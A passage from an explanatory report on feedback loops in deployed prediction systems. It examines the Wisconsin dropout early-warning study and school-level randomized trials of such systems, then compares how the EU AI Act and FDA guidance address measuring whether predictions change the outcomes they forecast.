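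graduated = α + τ · B + β · (u − 0.785) · B + γ · (u − 0.785) + error

where B is 1 if u is below 0.785 and 0 otherwise. The slopes γ and β allow graduation to vary with the score on each side of the threshold, and τ is the jump at the threshold itself. They used only students within one percentage point of the threshold, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. A second regression used the lower end of the range to compare low with moderate risk.

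| Change of label | Students compared | Effect on graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates suggest that a warning helped, which would make the feedback loop self-defeating, because the warning would make the outcome it predicted less likely. Both intervals include zero, but they also include effects of 5 points, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so the study does not show that the effect was close to zero. The standard error for the high-risk label was about 3.5 points, which gave the study only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true effect was 5 points. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 7,100 students that close to the threshold.

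The design could fail if someone had adjusted scores to move particular students across the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues found no unusual cluster of scores on either side, and students on both sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. The estimate for the high-risk label depended somewhat on how close to the threshold students had to be. It was 5.7 points for students within half a percentage point of the threshold and 2.4 points for those within two, and both intervals again included zero.

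There is also some doubt about who saw the labels. Login records exist only from 2018, after the students in the study had entered high school, so the researchers had to assume that districts that logged on later had also done so earlier.

### Effects away from the threshold

Even a precise estimate of zero at the threshold would not have shown that the system had no effect. The regression measures what happens when a student's label changes but the score hardly does. If a counsellor used the scores and ignored the labels, students at 75.4% and 75.6% would receive the same help and there would be no jump, though the scores could still have helped both students. Similarly, when nurses match their effort to the predicted risk, there is no threshold at which to look for a jump.

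Students near the threshold may also benefit more or less than others. A school with few tutors might use all of the tutors' time on students with scores of 30%, and never reach those who only just qualified as high risk. Or it might use the warnings to justify a programme for the whole year group, which would help students on both sides of the threshold equally. In either case, there would be no jump in outcomes at the threshold. The effect could instead be smaller away from the threshold, for example if students with very low scores had problems that tutoring could not solve.

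Perdomo and colleagues therefore tried a second test, based on predicting from predictions. They trained one model to predict graduation from the students' features and another that also received the system's score and label. If the predictions had influenced graduation, the second model might do better. The two models performed almost identically, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.863.

This test requires similar students to have received different predictions. The system was deterministic within any one year, but the state retrained it annually, so a student might have received a different score in another year. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may have been too small or not random enough for the test. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because each new model coincided with a new school year, and anything else that changed that year could have affected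 graduation.

Trials that randomize whole schools avoid most of these problems because they include the effects of scores, labels and school-wide programmes. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with about 38,000 students. About half of the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A second trial, of 41 schools over two years, led to similar conclusions.

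The fall in absence is among the clearest evidence of feedback from any system in use. Attendance is a standard input to early-warning systems, including Wisconsin's, so a system that improves attendance changes the distribution of its own inputs. Comparison with the control schools shows that the change did not come from outside. Wisconsin's system may not have had the same effect, because schools there may have responded differently.

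Nobody can now repeat the Wisconsin study with better data from the same system. The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it considered the system's future, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never systematically collected data on how schools responded to the scores. So even if the effect of the high-risk label had been clear, researchers could not have traced it to tutoring, counselling or any other response.

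### What regulators ask of operators

Article 15(4) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must take suitable measures to mitigate any such loops.

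This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it along with most other requirements for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include education and credit scoring. The date for Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law, is in August 2028.

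The wording of Article 15(4) leaves out several of the loops described above. Version 3 of the Scottish score did not learn after deployment, yet it may have altered the data used to train its successor. Scotland is outside the EU, but a similar system within it would raise the same question. The hospital's follow-up changes patients' outcomes but not their inputs, and the predictions that prompted it were correct, so it is doubtful that anyone would call them biased outputs. More importantly, the article requires developers to reduce and mitigate feedback loops but not to estimate their size, and without an estimate an operator cannot tell whether its mitigation has worked.

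Other articles of the Act require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers and users to keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is often too short for attribution, because an operator that deleted its logs then would lose the predictions before it knew the outcomes. The Scottish score predicts admissions over the following year. Wisconsin's model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so the effect of a score took about five years to reach the training data.

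In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. Its questions covered performance metrics, evaluation methods, data sources, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the devices. The request creates no obligations, but it shows which kinds of evidence the agency is considering.

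Joshi and colleagues had already criticized an earlier FDA principle that developers should monitor the performance of deployed models and manage the risks of retraining. They argue that monitoring performance is not enough and that developers should also measure how a device affects patients' outcomes. The hospital example, in which accuracy falls because patients do better, supports their argument. Balcarcel and colleagues note a similar gap in TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for publishing clinical prediction models, which does not require authors to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

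The table compares the records that attribution needs with those available in Scotland and Wisconsin and with the demands of the AI Act.

| Record | Scotland | Wisconsin | AI Act (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, with dates and versions | kept | kept | event logs, for at least six months |
| Who saw each prediction | not in the data studied | logins by district, from 2018 | not specified for most systems |
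| What people did in response | prescriptions, but no other GP records | not collected systematically | not specified |
| Outcomes | admissions and deaths within a year | graduation, about five years later | no set follow-up period |
| Similar people without the prediction, or with a different one | none | students on either side of a threshold | not required |

The last row matters most because logging alone cannot provide a comparison. A regulator that wanted operators to measure feedback would have to ask them to plan a comparison before deployment, such as a silent trial followed by a staggered introduction in randomly chosen wards.
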